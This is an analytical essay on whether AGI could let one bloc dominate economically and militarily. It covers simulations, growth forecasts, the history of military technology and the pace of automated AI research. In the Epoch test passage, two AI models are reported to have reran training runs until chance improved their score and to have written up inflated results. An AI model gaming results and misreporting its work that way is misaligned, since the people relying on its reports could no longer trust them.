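A hardware shortage at first holds the leader back, since a bloc can't run more AI than it has chips for. But a richer bloc can buy more chips and data centres, and if it reinvests enough of its income, the shortage starts to hurt the follower more than the leader. This can happen whether investment is fast or slow. Even when investment is slow and hardware is scarce, so that every delay in the model operates at once, a lead can grow as income buys hardware, hardware allows deployment, and deployment improves the AI.

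Nobody knows the real values of most of these quantities, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and ran the model 4,000 times, simulating 20 years each time. The leader's head start was 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and investment was fast in half the runs and slow in the other half. In about 21 per cent of the runs, the blocs converged. In about 51 per cent, the leader became at least 100 times as rich as the follower, which requires it to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster. In the remaining 28 per cent, the blocs were diverging but the gap was still below a hundredfold after 20 years.

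A longer head start hardly affected whether the blocs converged. They did so in 20 to 24 per cent of runs for every combination of head start and investment speed. But the share of runs that reached a hundredfold gap rose from 39 per cent with a three-month head start and slow investment to 62 per cent with a two-year head start and fast investment.

These results aren't probabilities that AGI leads to dominance, and Sytsma doesn't offer them as a forecast. They depend heavily on the ranges chosen for the parameters. Sytsma drew λx evenly from the range −0.30 to 0.50, so in about five runs out of eight better AI speeds up its own improvement by assumption. Nearly 80 per cent of those runs reached a hundredfold gap, accounting for 1,942 of the 2,024 runs that did. Only 82 of the other 1,500 or so runs, about one in 18, reached a gap that large. Nearly all of those 82 depended on the leader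 reinvesting its income in hardware, and only two on the development flywheel alone.

Sytsma is right that a decisive economic advantage doesn't strictly require self-improving AI, but extreme dominance was rare without it. In the runs that diverged more slowly, the leader was on average only about 30 per cent richer than the follower after 20 years, a smaller lead than the word "decisive" suggests.

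Sytsma then tested whether the follower could still prevent a hundredfold gap if it waited to act until the leader was five times as rich. One policy, "full-stack denial", combines tight controls on advanced chips with measures that stop the leader from turning its income into more hardware. A milder one, "ecosystem containment", uses technical standards and limits on government purchases to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets.

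If AI was speeding up its own improvement, neither policy did much at that point. The strongest denial prevented a hundredfold gap in about 12 per cent of runs, and containment did so in less than 1 per cent. In the other runs, medium-strength denial prevented such a gap in 68 per cent of cases, strong denial in 93 per cent, and containment in between 10 and 19 per cent, though there were only slightly more than 80 of these runs.

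Acting earlier helped most when AI was improving itself. In those cases, strong denial prevented about a quarter of the hundredfold gaps if the follower began early, and that share fell quickly as the follower waited longer. Sytsma concludes that the timing of denial matters more than its intensity. That seems right for self-improving AI, but less clearly so for the slower routes to dominance, where strong denial worked about equally well across a range of early starting points.

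It is also unclear how the follower could do any of this. It would have to control something that the leader needed, such as ASML's machines, and if the follower bloc had only a fifth of the leader's income, its suppliers might prefer to sell to the leader. The model just changes the numbers when the policy begins, and leaves out any costs to the follower or response from the leader.

The model's biggest assumption is that AI can fully substitute for human labour, so an economy can keep adding AI workers without running short of people. Sytsma also works through a version in which some work still needs people. Extra AI then adds less to output while people still do much of the work, so the income gap appears more slowly, but Sytsma thinks a decisive advantage could still develop. Both versions treat the economy as if it made a single good. Most economists who expect modest growth think this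 leaves out the main obstacle, that some kinds of work will be much harder to automate than others.

### Why many economists expect modest growth

AI hasn't yet changed American economic growth much. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate that building data centres has raised GDP by only about 0.3 per cent, because the United States imports most of the equipment. He thinks AI is beginning to raise productivity too, but says the signs are small and debatable. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), by four Federal Reserve economists, similarly reports that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, and that the recent improvement in productivity probably has causes that predate generative AI.

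*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reviews several forecasts for the next decade, which vary widely. Daron Acemoglu of MIT estimated in 2024 that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimated 0.5 to 1.3 points. According to the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, both papers use the same formula, and their results differ because the economists chose different inputs. Neither estimate is much use for predicting the effects of AGI. Aghion and Bunel began with the tasks that GPT-4, a 2023 model, could do with the help of extra software, and Acemoglu estimated what firms would realistically adopt in the near term.

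The survey by Karger and colleagues is more useful here because it asked economists to suppose that AI becomes extremely capable. In its "rapid" scenario, by 2030 AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, does years of research in months or days, and runs robots that can work in any home or factory. The median economist still expected annual growth of only 3.5 per cent in that scenario, compared with 2.5 per cent overall. When the survey closed in February 2026, economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 per cent chance. They might give it a higher chance now, but that wouldn't settle the argument about growth. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree about growth mostly because they disagree about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and much less because of how fast they expect AI to improve.

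The economists weren't very sure of the 3.5 per cent. Their 80 per cent range for 2050 in the rapid scenario ran from 1 to 7 per cent. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, gives their reasons. Electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity after firms began to use them. Power plants, data centres and robot factories take years to build, and chips and energy may run short. The population is ageing, and trade wars or real wars could cancel some of the gains. Several economists pointed out that no developed economy has ever sustained double-digit growth.

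Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, offers a more general reason in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). He compares production to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. If AI makes some steps nearly free, the other steps limit how much the economy can produce. Software, for instance, makes up about 2 per cent of GDP, so even an infinite supply of it would make a country only about 2 per cent richer if the rest of the economy stayed the same. Growth speeds up a lot only when machines can do the vast majority of the steps.

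*Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), on the economics blog Conversable Economist, notes that Jones still expects AI to be the most transformative technology of the modern era. But a model he built with Christopher Tonetti gives output only 4 per cent higher by 2040, and a growth explosion that might be detectable some time after 2100, according to Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*. If everything improves as quickly as computer chips have, the same model gives growth of 13 per cent a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts at least 30 per cent by then, on the view that automation will come sooner than Jones assumes.

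Weak links could still slow growth even though AGI, by definition, can do nearly all the cognitive steps. Some work is physical, and robots may come later than AGI. People may also have to keep checking what AI does. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) calls this verification the ultimate weak link, since even if AI does 99 per cent of the work, the 1 per cent that needs human oversight could hold everything up. That would depend on people continuing to insist on checking, and a country in a race might decide not to.

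Bottlenecks also matter less if they disappear quickly. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts Jones's work with a newer model by Davidson and colleagues, in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks as long as AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough. The outcome therefore depends mainly on how long the last few tasks take to automate. Past technologies are a poor guide to this because none of them could help automate the work that was left.

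Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that explosive growth is possible in theory, since even a standard textbook model produces it if machines can replace labour. They are also very optimistic about what AI will be able to do. But they think growth above 10 per cent is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and that 4 to 5 per cent is a more reasonable baseline. They are responding to Aschenbrenner and to people in the AI industry such as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has suggested growth of 10 to 15 per cent.

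They argue that several conditions would all have to be met. Automation would have to be fast and reach the whole economy, including research. People would have to keep spending heavily on what AI makes. If those goods become very cheap, people may spend more on things AI can't provide, such as land or the company of other people, in which case further progress in AI would add little to GDP. Somebody would also have to buy all the extra output, and firms would have to expect this before they invested. Finally, AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy too much of what the economy produces.

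Moll and Imas recommend considering how rich a country will be before considering its growth rate. An economy that grows by 4.7 per cent a year doubles in 15 years. One that grows by 16.6 per cent a year is ten times as large after 15 years and a hundred times as large after 30. This is a good way to see how extreme some industry forecasts are, though it doesn't show that they are wrong. Moll and Imas have bet that American growth per person will stay below 15 per cent in every year through 2033, which is a safer claim than the one in their essay.

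Sytsma's earlier paper, *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (2025), falls between the two camps. It compares a world where AI only assists people with one where it can replace them completely. On average, the second economy grows 3.8 percentage points a year faster, and by 2045 it is about 3.6 times as large. A few runs with explosive growth pull up the average growth difference; the median is 2.6 points. The largest gains come when AI does at least 90 per cent of research work, which fits Jones's view that automating most of the links isn't enough.

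How soon growth could make the United States dominant depends heavily on which forecast is right. If the United States grew at 4.5 per cent a year, in the middle of Moll and Imas's range, and the rest of the world grew at 3 per cent, the American share of world output would rise from 25 per cent to about 29 per cent after 15 years. It would take about 76 years to reach the half required for Davidson's argument. If the United States instead grew at 13 per cent, the rate in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, it would take about 12 years. A government that expected the slower path would have little reason to seize a lab now for economic dominance. Even on the faster path, the United States would pull away only if other countries couldn't speed up their own growth with the same AI.

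## How economic strength becomes military strength, and how long it takes

A country that outgrew its rivals would still have to turn some of its output into armed force. The industrial revolution shows that this can happen on a large scale. In 1790 Europe and India each made about a quarter of the world's manufactured goods, and China made about a third. By 1900 Europe made 62 per cent, China 6 per cent and India less than 2 per cent. CNAS (2021), an American think tank, links this shift to Europeans' occupation or control of more than 80 per cent of the world's land by 1914. But that took more than a century. A government deciding what to do about AI companies would want to know whether turning economic strength from AGI into military strength will take decades or months.

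### Factories, money, people and suppliers

Long wars depend heavily on factories. Britain had 154 aeroplanes when the First World War began in August 1914, and four years later its factories were making 30,000 a year. In the Second World War American industry made more than 250,000 planes, more than Britain and Germany combined. Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe trace much of this capacity to electricity in *Engines of Power* (2021). In older factories a single steam engine drove all the machines through shafts and belts. Once each machine had its own electric motor, firms could standardize the flow of work and expand their plants, which made mass production possible. Electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the power in American factories in 1899 and 55 per cent in 1919.

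When the United States entered the Second World War, its industry already had experience making complicated products in huge numbers. Its use of fuels and primary electricity rose by 46 per cent between 1939 and 1944, far less than its arms production did, so much of the extra output must have come from factories that switched from civilian goods.

A rich country can also outspend a poorer one with less strain. If its economy is five times as large and it spends 3 per cent of output on its armed forces, it spends 50 per cent more than a rival that devotes 10 per cent. But money can't quickly replace missing industry. In the mid-1930s Fascist Italy spent more on defence than Britain, France or the United States did, yet in 1938 it had only 2.8 per cent of the world's manufacturing. It entered the war with biplanes that flew at half the speed of Allied aircraft, and with tanks that carried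 two machine guns and weighed 3.5 tons, compared with 20 tons for Allied tanks.

Weak industry affects soldiers' skills as well as their equipment. The engine of the Soviet T-62 tank reportedly wore out after 500 hours or less, so the army kept its weapons in storage and brought them out for exercises only once or twice a year. Weak industry also makes it hard to replace imports in wartime. Before 1914 Russia imported high-voltage transformers and electrical measuring instruments, and when the war cut off these imports, Russian industry couldn't make its own, even with government help.

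### Why total output misleads

The published version of *Engines of power* (Ding and Dafoe 2023) draws on a study by the political scientist Michael Beckley of hundreds of battles between 1898 and 1987. Beckley divided the attacker's casualties by the defender's in each battle, and found that the side with the higher income per head did better. This held even after he allowed for the number of troops, tanks, aircraft and guns on each side, and for differences in education, culture, democracy and political stability. Once he included all these factors, military spending per soldier no longer predicted the result, but income per head still did. The pattern also held when he used energy or steel production per head instead of income.

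Income per head roughly measures how efficiently a country produces things, while total output also depends on population. In 1850 India's economy was about twice the size of Britain's, but Britain had four times the income per head, and Britain dominated India.

Size still matters, because an army that inflicts more casualties than it suffers can still lose to a much larger one. Beckley treats a country's total resources as a measure of the quantity of its forces, and its development as a measure of their quality. This distinction affects the argument that a bloc with more than half of world output could dominate everyone else. A bloc that reached that share by admitting new members would be larger but no more efficient, while a country that reached it through automation would be both larger and more efficient.

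Income per head might become a less reliable guide to military strength after AGI. It has probably predicted success in battle partly because people who can run efficient factories and offices can also run efficient armies. A country that became rich by renting AI from abroad would have the income without the skills or the machines, and a war could cut off its access to the AI.

### Ding and Dafoe's theory

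Both pathways, more weapons and better armed forces, appear in Ding and Dafoe's theory of how general-purpose technologies change warfare. Ding and Dafoe distinguish these technologies from ones that merely have both civilian and military uses. Aircraft engines, for example, kept improving and prompted other inventions, but they have too few uses to be general-purpose. Computers qualify because armed forces use them to aim weapons, break codes, manage supplies and do much else.

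According to the theory, a general-purpose technology affects armed forces in three ways:

- Broadly. It leads to many different military innovations, most of them unglamorous, and the total effect depends on all of them together. This also makes the effect hard to foresee.
- Indirectly. It makes industry as a whole more productive, so the country can produce more and better weapons of every kind.
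- Late. The largest effects come decades after the original invention, because they need further inventions, new skills and new ways of organising people.

Factories went through the same delay. Industry had electric generators from the 1870s, but electricity didn't have its full effect on manufacturing productivity until the 1920s. Firms that only replaced a steam engine with one big electric motor saved very little energy. To get the full benefit, they had to rebuild the factory around electricity.

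Ding and Dafoe expect a general-purpose technology to favour armed forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry in that particular technology, even among developed countries. The civilian economy has many more uses for such a technology than the military does, so most of the engineers, investment and improvements are there. An army can develop one device by itself, but it needs civilian suppliers and many trained people to use the technology everywhere. Nuclear weapons are different, since a country can maintain an arsenal without much of a civilian nuclear industry.

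### How electricity changed armed forces

Electricity fits the first part of the theory well. The French used searchlights against the Prussians besieging Paris in 1870. Telegraphs helped Prussia mobilise quickly for the same war. Militaries later adopted electrically fired guns, radio, jamming and radar. The dreadnought relied on electrical range-finders and communications to let one officer direct all its heavy guns together.

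People at the time were bad at predicting any of this. Many expected electric death rays, and in 1911 a magazine described waves of electricity that would make guns and explosives obsolete by 1950. Even Bradley Fiske, the American naval officer who did the most to promote electricity in the fleet, wrote in 1904 that radio had no military use.

Ding and Dafoe draw their evidence for the delay from the histories of particular inventions. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, and the Royal Navy had wireless telegraphs in 1900 and a patchy worldwide network by 1914. The German air force didn't have a full set of radio equipment until 1938. The Royal Navy began firing guns electrically in the early 1870s, but in 1914 only about half the ships in its battle fleet could direct all their guns from one place.

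Equipment was often available long before navies made good use of it. The US Navy could have adopted radio in 1899 but took about 15 years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw that it would let people on land give them orders.

Ding and Dafoe test the claim about civilian industry by comparing Britain with Russia. Britain had strong electrical firms and many trained engineers, and in the First World War it was very successful at intercepting and decoding German messages. Russia was a major military power that tried hard to catch up. Its armed forces paid for research, trained scientists and bought more electricity than anyone else in the country. Their successes included electric mines that Japan sent officers to study in 1877, and the first use of radio jamming in combat, in 1904. But at the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had only 25 telephones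 and a handful of Morse machines. The Russians lacked the equipment and training to encrypt their messages properly, so the Germans could read their marching orders, and they captured 100,000 Russian soldiers.

Russia was also much poorer than Britain, which could explain the whole difference. Ding and Dafoe use submarines as a control. Navies adopted them in the same period, and they also disrupted naval warfare, but they weren't a general-purpose technology. If Russia had failed because it was poor or its officers were conservative, it should have failed at submarines too. But it had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the war, two of its classes matched the best foreign designs, and its submarines fought effectively in the Black Sea.

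The comparison is clever, but submarines are an imperfect control. Russian submarines needed German diesel-electric engines, so they partly depended on the electrical industry that Russia lacked. More importantly, a small group of specialists can build 18 submarines, while equipping an army of millions takes mass production. Rifles might have been a better control, since they aren't a general-purpose technology either but an army needs them in large numbers. Russia sent many soldiers into battle without rifles, which suggests that it was short of industry in general and that its weak electrical industry was only part of the problem. The case is good evidence that armed forces can't modernise far ahead of their country's economy. It is weaker evidence for Ding and Dafoe's more specific claim about industry in one technology, and they accept that a single case can't establish a general rule.

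### The view that commercial technology narrows military gaps

Drezner (2019), in *Technological change and international relations*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about who benefits. He expects general-purpose technologies to spread quickly to countries that are behind, and so to do more to level the balance of power than "prestige" technologies such as space exploration. Private firms develop general-purpose technologies at fairly low fixed cost, while prestige technologies need governments and a lot of money at the start.

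In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Michael Horowitz (2018) applies a similar argument to AI. He points out that software that labels holiday photos does much the same job as software that labels video from military drones. If companies continue to lead the field and armies can adapt their products, military AI will spread quickly and the first country to develop it won't keep its advantage for long. Horowitz compares this with international competition in steel and chemicals in the late nineteenth century. However, he adds that the best military uses of AI might have no commercial equivalent, and that the necessary computing power might be too expensive for all but the richest companies and countries.

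The two sides disagree partly about what counts as having a technology. Ding and Dafoe wouldn't say an army had electrified because it had bought one dynamo, and by that standard Drezner and Horowitz are describing only the start of adoption. A drone that recognises tanks could spread within a few years, but the ability to redesign a whole army and its supply system around AI probably won't. Drezner's argument also depends on fixed costs being low, which is hard to reconcile with what frontier developers now spend on data centres.

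But Horowitz is right that a leader can waste its advantage. Britain's navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but mostly thought of it as a way to spot targets for battleships. The American and Japanese navies saw that it could be a floating airfield. In *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, Horowitz again expects the first country to adopt AI to gain only limited advantages in most areas, and says armed forces may have to reorganise to use it well. So the leader's stronger industry gives it an opportunity to build military strength, but a better-organised challenger might still do so first.

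Ding and Dafoe's view seems more important for the economic channel. To win by outproducing its rivals, a country needs more chips, power stations and factories, which are much harder to copy than software. It doesn't need exclusive use of any particular algorithm.

### Would AGI shorten the delay?

Ding and Dafoe suggest that if AI follows the same timetable as electricity, counting from the deep learning breakthroughs of the early 2010s, its largest military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s. They acknowledge that countries may adopt technologies faster now. They also wrote before AI systems could do much engineering by themselves. One of their main reasons for expecting a delay is that armed forces need many skilled people to adapt general systems to particular jobs. AGI could do that work itself, so the shortage of engineers that held Russia back might disappear for any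 country with enough computing power.

Invention would speed up too. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. It expects mathematics and computer science to speed up more than fields that need slow or expensive experiments, while people would still think and make decisions at the usual pace. For people, it says, this would be like living through the twentieth century while awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

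As with Jones's weak links, the slow steps would determine how long the whole process takes. Suppose that AI would ordinarily take 40 years to transform armed forces. If AGI made every step ten times as fast, it would take four years. But if ten of the 40 years went to steps AGI couldn't speed up, it would take 13.

Some of those slow steps are physical, such as building factories and testing weapons in real weather. Others are political. Legislatures vote on budgets once a year, and officers might not want a better radio even if an AGI could design it in an afternoon. A government could avoid some of this resistance by building new automated forces alongside the old ones, but it would still have to decide to fund and trust them.

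Rivalry might help overcome this reluctance. *Technological Change and the International System*, which covers the past two hundred years, found that states adopt technology faster when power is less concentrated and they have more competitors to worry about. It attributes this to leaders' fear of attack or coercion.

Competition between the United States and China could therefore shorten the delay. If one of them pulled far ahead, its government would probably feel less need to hurry.

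Based on this evidence, I think the delay would be years for most of the armed forces, and months only for work done mainly in software, such as analysing intelligence or finding flaws in computer systems.

### Mobilising companies or taking them over

If the conversion takes years, a government can leave AI companies in private hands and still get what it needs from them when war threatens. In the First World War, the US War Industries Board restricted civilian electricity use in important industrial centres to keep arms factories supplied. Many leading electrical manufacturers estimated that 90 to 95 per cent of their plants were serving the government's needs. Britain later paid for "shadow factories" to make more aircraft and had electrical manufacturers manage them. With AI, a government could sign contracts in peacetime and reserve the right to take over computing power in an emergency,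 which would be a form of compelled service.

Seizing the labs early could be counterproductive. Ding and Dafoe think armed forces need links to a wide base of AI engineers more than they need star researchers. Aschenbrenner's Project would instead prioritize the star researchers, moving a few hundred of the best to a secure site.

If conversion took only months, military planners would have to count a rival's factories and data centres as part of its armed forces. A rival whose robot factories could switch from cars to missiles over a winter would be dangerous before it had built any missiles. Planners would want to redirect their own country's factories and data centres just as quickly, and they would want the legal powers in place beforehand, since there might be no time to pass a law. They might then want to extend the secrecy and exclusive control they now demand for weapons to much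 of the economy. Seizing a lab wouldn't be enough, because most of the factories would belong to other companies.

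## Automated research as the point where the two channels meet

Automated research and development is research and engineering done mainly by AI systems, including research on AI itself. A frontier developer owns few factories, but it could soon own AI systems that design what other companies' factories make. It could use the same systems to work on a drug, a missile or its own next model, so they would be a source of both military and economic power.

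### One workforce with several uses

Human scientists are hard to reassign. A chemist who has spent fifteen years on battery materials can't start designing radars next month. AI researchers would be copies of one model running on the same chips, so their owner could move 10,000 of them from batteries to radar by giving them different instructions, data and tools. A country's civilian research capacity would then also be military research capacity, at least for work that a computer can do.

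On 7 August 2026, OpenAI had early evidence that Astra, its newest model, might have cyber capabilities that the company classes as critical, so it confined Astra to more secure research systems. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), the computing power going to one kind of training on Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent in the following week. The amount going to other models rose by 17 per cent, which offset about 85 per cent of the drop. Astra was also an example of mixed value, since OpenAI was developing it for customers and then had to treat it as a possible source of serious cyberattacks.

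Switching to military work would usually be harder than this. AI researchers looking for submarines would need sonar recordings and trials at sea, which navies have and AI companies don't. So even a state that didn't control the researchers would control some of what they needed.

AI research differs from the other uses because a better AI model can help to build its successor. The *Technical primer* that Britain's AI Security Institute published in November 2026 calls the fully automated version of this loop recursive self-improvement, and warns that it could bring forward capabilities with both civilian and harmful uses, including offensive hacking.

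### When better AI speeds up its own improvement

Such a loop doesn't have to make progress faster and faster, because new ideas usually get harder to find. Economists often describe these two forces with an equation like this one:

growth rate of A = k × R^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of the technology, R is the research input, and k sets the overall pace. λ measures how much extra research speeds up progress. If λ is 1, doubling R doubles the rate of progress. λ is lower if researchers duplicate each other's work. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the technology improves.

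When people do the research, R grows as fast as companies can hire. When AI does it, R grows with A, and the loop works like this:

1. The AI becomes twice as good. On the simplest assumption, this doubles the research input.
2. The extra research multiplies the rate of progress by 2^λ.
3. The easiest improvements are now gone, which divides the rate of progress by 2^β.
4. Overall, the rate changes by a factor of 2^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, each doubling takes less time than the one before. If λ is smaller, each takes longer.

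Suppose two developers both start with a technology level of 1, growing at 50 per cent a year, and λ is 1 for both. For the first developer, β is 0.5, so each doubling of its technology level makes progress about 41 per cent faster. For the second, β is 1.5, so each doubling makes progress about 29 per cent slower.

| Year | Technology if β = 0.5 | Technology if β = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
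| 1 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 16 | 3.1 |
| 3.6 | 100 | 3.6 |

The second developer reaches 100 in year 36. The equation gives the first developer infinite technology in year 4, so it must break down before then, like the growth equation for whole economies. But after one year, the two developers look so similar that an observer with noisy data probably couldn't tell them apart. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reaches a similar conclusion. Experts at the center's July 2025 workshop on automated AI research disagreed about whether progress would accelerate or level off, and the report warns that an extreme acceleration may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

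We can still try to estimate which side of the threshold AI is on. If technology has been improving at a steady rate, research effort must have grown just fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In the equation, λ times the growth rate of research effort then equals β times the growth rate of technology. So if technology has improved faster than research effort has grown, λ must be larger than β.

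Eth and Davidson (2025) applied this kind of test to AI software in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, measuring effort by the number of human researchers. They found that software had probably improved faster than the research workforce had grown. They concluded that the first AI systems able to do all of AI development might produce far more capable ones within months, even without new chips.

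But those human researchers also got more computing power every year. If the added computing power explains part of their progress, the test overstates how much extra researchers would help a lab with a fixed stock of chips.

### Chips, experiments and factories

Automated researchers have to test their ideas, and experiments use a lot of computing power. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, makes the simple assumption that labour and computing power for experiments are about equally important. Then a hundred times as many researchers with the same chips would make research only ten times as fast. This would cut λ in the example from 1 to 0.5, which would put the first developer exactly at the threshold, and its technology would grow at a steady 50 per cent a year instead of exploding. Automated researchers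 also need chips to run on, so a lab would have to choose between running more researchers and running more experiments.

Training also takes time. If each new model takes four months to train, a lab can produce only three generations a year, however good its ideas are. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have made experiments and training more efficient in the past, so both could get shorter. They could, but so far developers have mostly used these gains to train bigger models. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that better algorithms have been cutting the computing power needed for a given performance about threefold a year. Yet the computing power used in notable training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010.

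Industrial research could feed back into AI too, since better chip factories would make more chips for AI researchers to run on. But it also has to wait for physical tests, and each round of feedback would require building another factory. Progress in AI software would therefore probably speed up before progress in anything that has to be manufactured.

### A technology explosion or broad automation

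*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, forecasts a century's progress in a decade, based on how fast the number of researchers could grow. It estimates that the world's research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. It also estimates that AI's total cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times as fast as humanity's, because models are improving, running more efficiently and getting more chips. This growth hardly matters while AI does only a tiny share of research. But if AI did 1 per cent as much research as people do, and its contribution grew tenfold a year, which is well below the paper's estimate, it would match all human researchers after two years and do ten times as much as them after three.

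They illustrate this by squeezing the years from 1925 to 2025 into a single decade. The Manhattan Project would start in October 1926, and the first bomb would fall on Hiroshima three months later. Their list of inventions from that century includes penicillin, synthetic fertilisers and solar power as well as jet aircraft, biological weapons and the atomic bomb. A country that led such a surge would get, at about the same time, the means to become rich and the means to win wars.

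Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, then at the research group Epoch AI, made the opposing case in *Most AI Value Will Come From Broad Automation, Not From R&D* (2025). They expect AI to transform the economy mainly by doing ordinary work. By their account, research and development spending explains only about a fifth of the growth in American labour productivity since 1988, while about half came from giving workers more machines and other capital. Automating research alone would therefore leave most sources of growth unchanged. They also argue that research takes much more than abstract reasoning. An AI that could handle equipment, work with colleagues and keep a project going for months could do most other jobs too, so automation should already be spreading through the economy by the time AI takes over research.

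This is a good argument about the economic channel, and it fits Charles Jones's view that a few very productive steps can't speed up a whole economy by themselves. It applies much less to the military channel. A method for finding missile trucks would add almost nothing to labour productivity, but it might be worth more to a government than a whole industry.

Events in 2026 also count against Erdil and Barnett's expectation that AI will automate much of the wider economy before it automates AI research. Most American firms still use AI lightly or not at all, while AI agents at OpenAI now work more hours than the human researchers do. Defenders of Erdil and Barnett could reasonably answer that these agents are still far from doing a researcher's whole job.

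### How much AI research AI does now

OpenAI's September report found that by mid-August, agents in its research organisation were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for each day of human work. Before June, the agents had done less work in total than the humans. The median researcher's daily AI use was worth a little over $600 at customer prices. It had risen to $2,400 by the time OpenAI published *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) on 18 November. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users reach up to $23,000 a day.

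Hours and dollars measure only how much AI the researchers use. OpenAI also estimates how often the agents succeed. In October they completed without help 46 per cent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. They succeeded 79 per cent of the time when monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of the time when writing the code that runs finished models. According to the September report, people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

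METR compares models with skilled people on a fixed set of tasks. A model's "time horizon" is how long skilled people need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, which is roughly tenfold growth a year. The best public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks whose answers a computer can check.

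The trend is more reliable than the exact figure. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, repeated an earlier METR analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent, but a plausible systematic error could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Equal proportional increases in the horizon may not be equally hard, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

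Models do worse when success depends on judgement. METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). This weakness matters for the feedback loop because someone has to decide which experiments are worth running.

Epoch AI tested two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, on a whole research project (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access, and had to invent a training method that beat a strong existing one. Epoch then compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen.

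Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15 per cent after Epoch allowed for how much Sol's method slowed training. Sol also seemed to have copied older ideas. Fable 5 made no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups made the results look better than they were, so people had to check everything. Newer models, whose training data probably included the human method, still didn't match it. This is a single task with a small budget, and the leading labs have stronger unreleased models, but the result is good evidence that public models couldn't yet replace a research team in autumn 2026.

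AI systems can still make a research team much faster. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's work, conducting about fifteen staff interviews and studying internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure was only 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

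If AI has doubled the speed of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra reasons that capabilities also depend on training compute, whose growth hasn't accelerated, so software must be improving two to three times as fast. If labour counts only as much as experiments do, research labour must have increased by the square of that, or about four to nine times. As the easy ideas run out, researchers need still more help to keep up the new pace, so Cotra roughly estimates a tenfold increase. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold speed-up. The two figures are close, but people's impressions of their own productivity aren't very reliable, and Cotra's figure would change a lot with a different assumption about how much experiments matter.

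Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks METR's findings rule out the view that a lack of chips would stop extra research labour from having much effect, because progress roughly doubled without faster growth in computing power. But the shortage could still become serious later. Davidson now expects full automation of AI research much sooner than before, but is unsure whether the feedback loop would then keep progress accelerating. He estimates that even if it didn't, fully automated research would make AI progress two to three times as fast.

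### Anthropic's results on lattice cryptography

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, with results that one of its internal Claude models had found. Lattice cryptography protects secrets with mathematical problems about grids of points in many dimensions, and governments are adopting it because it should withstand quantum computers. One paper describes a new quantum attack on certain lattice problems, and the other three support the security of some lattice systems, according to The Record's *AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026).

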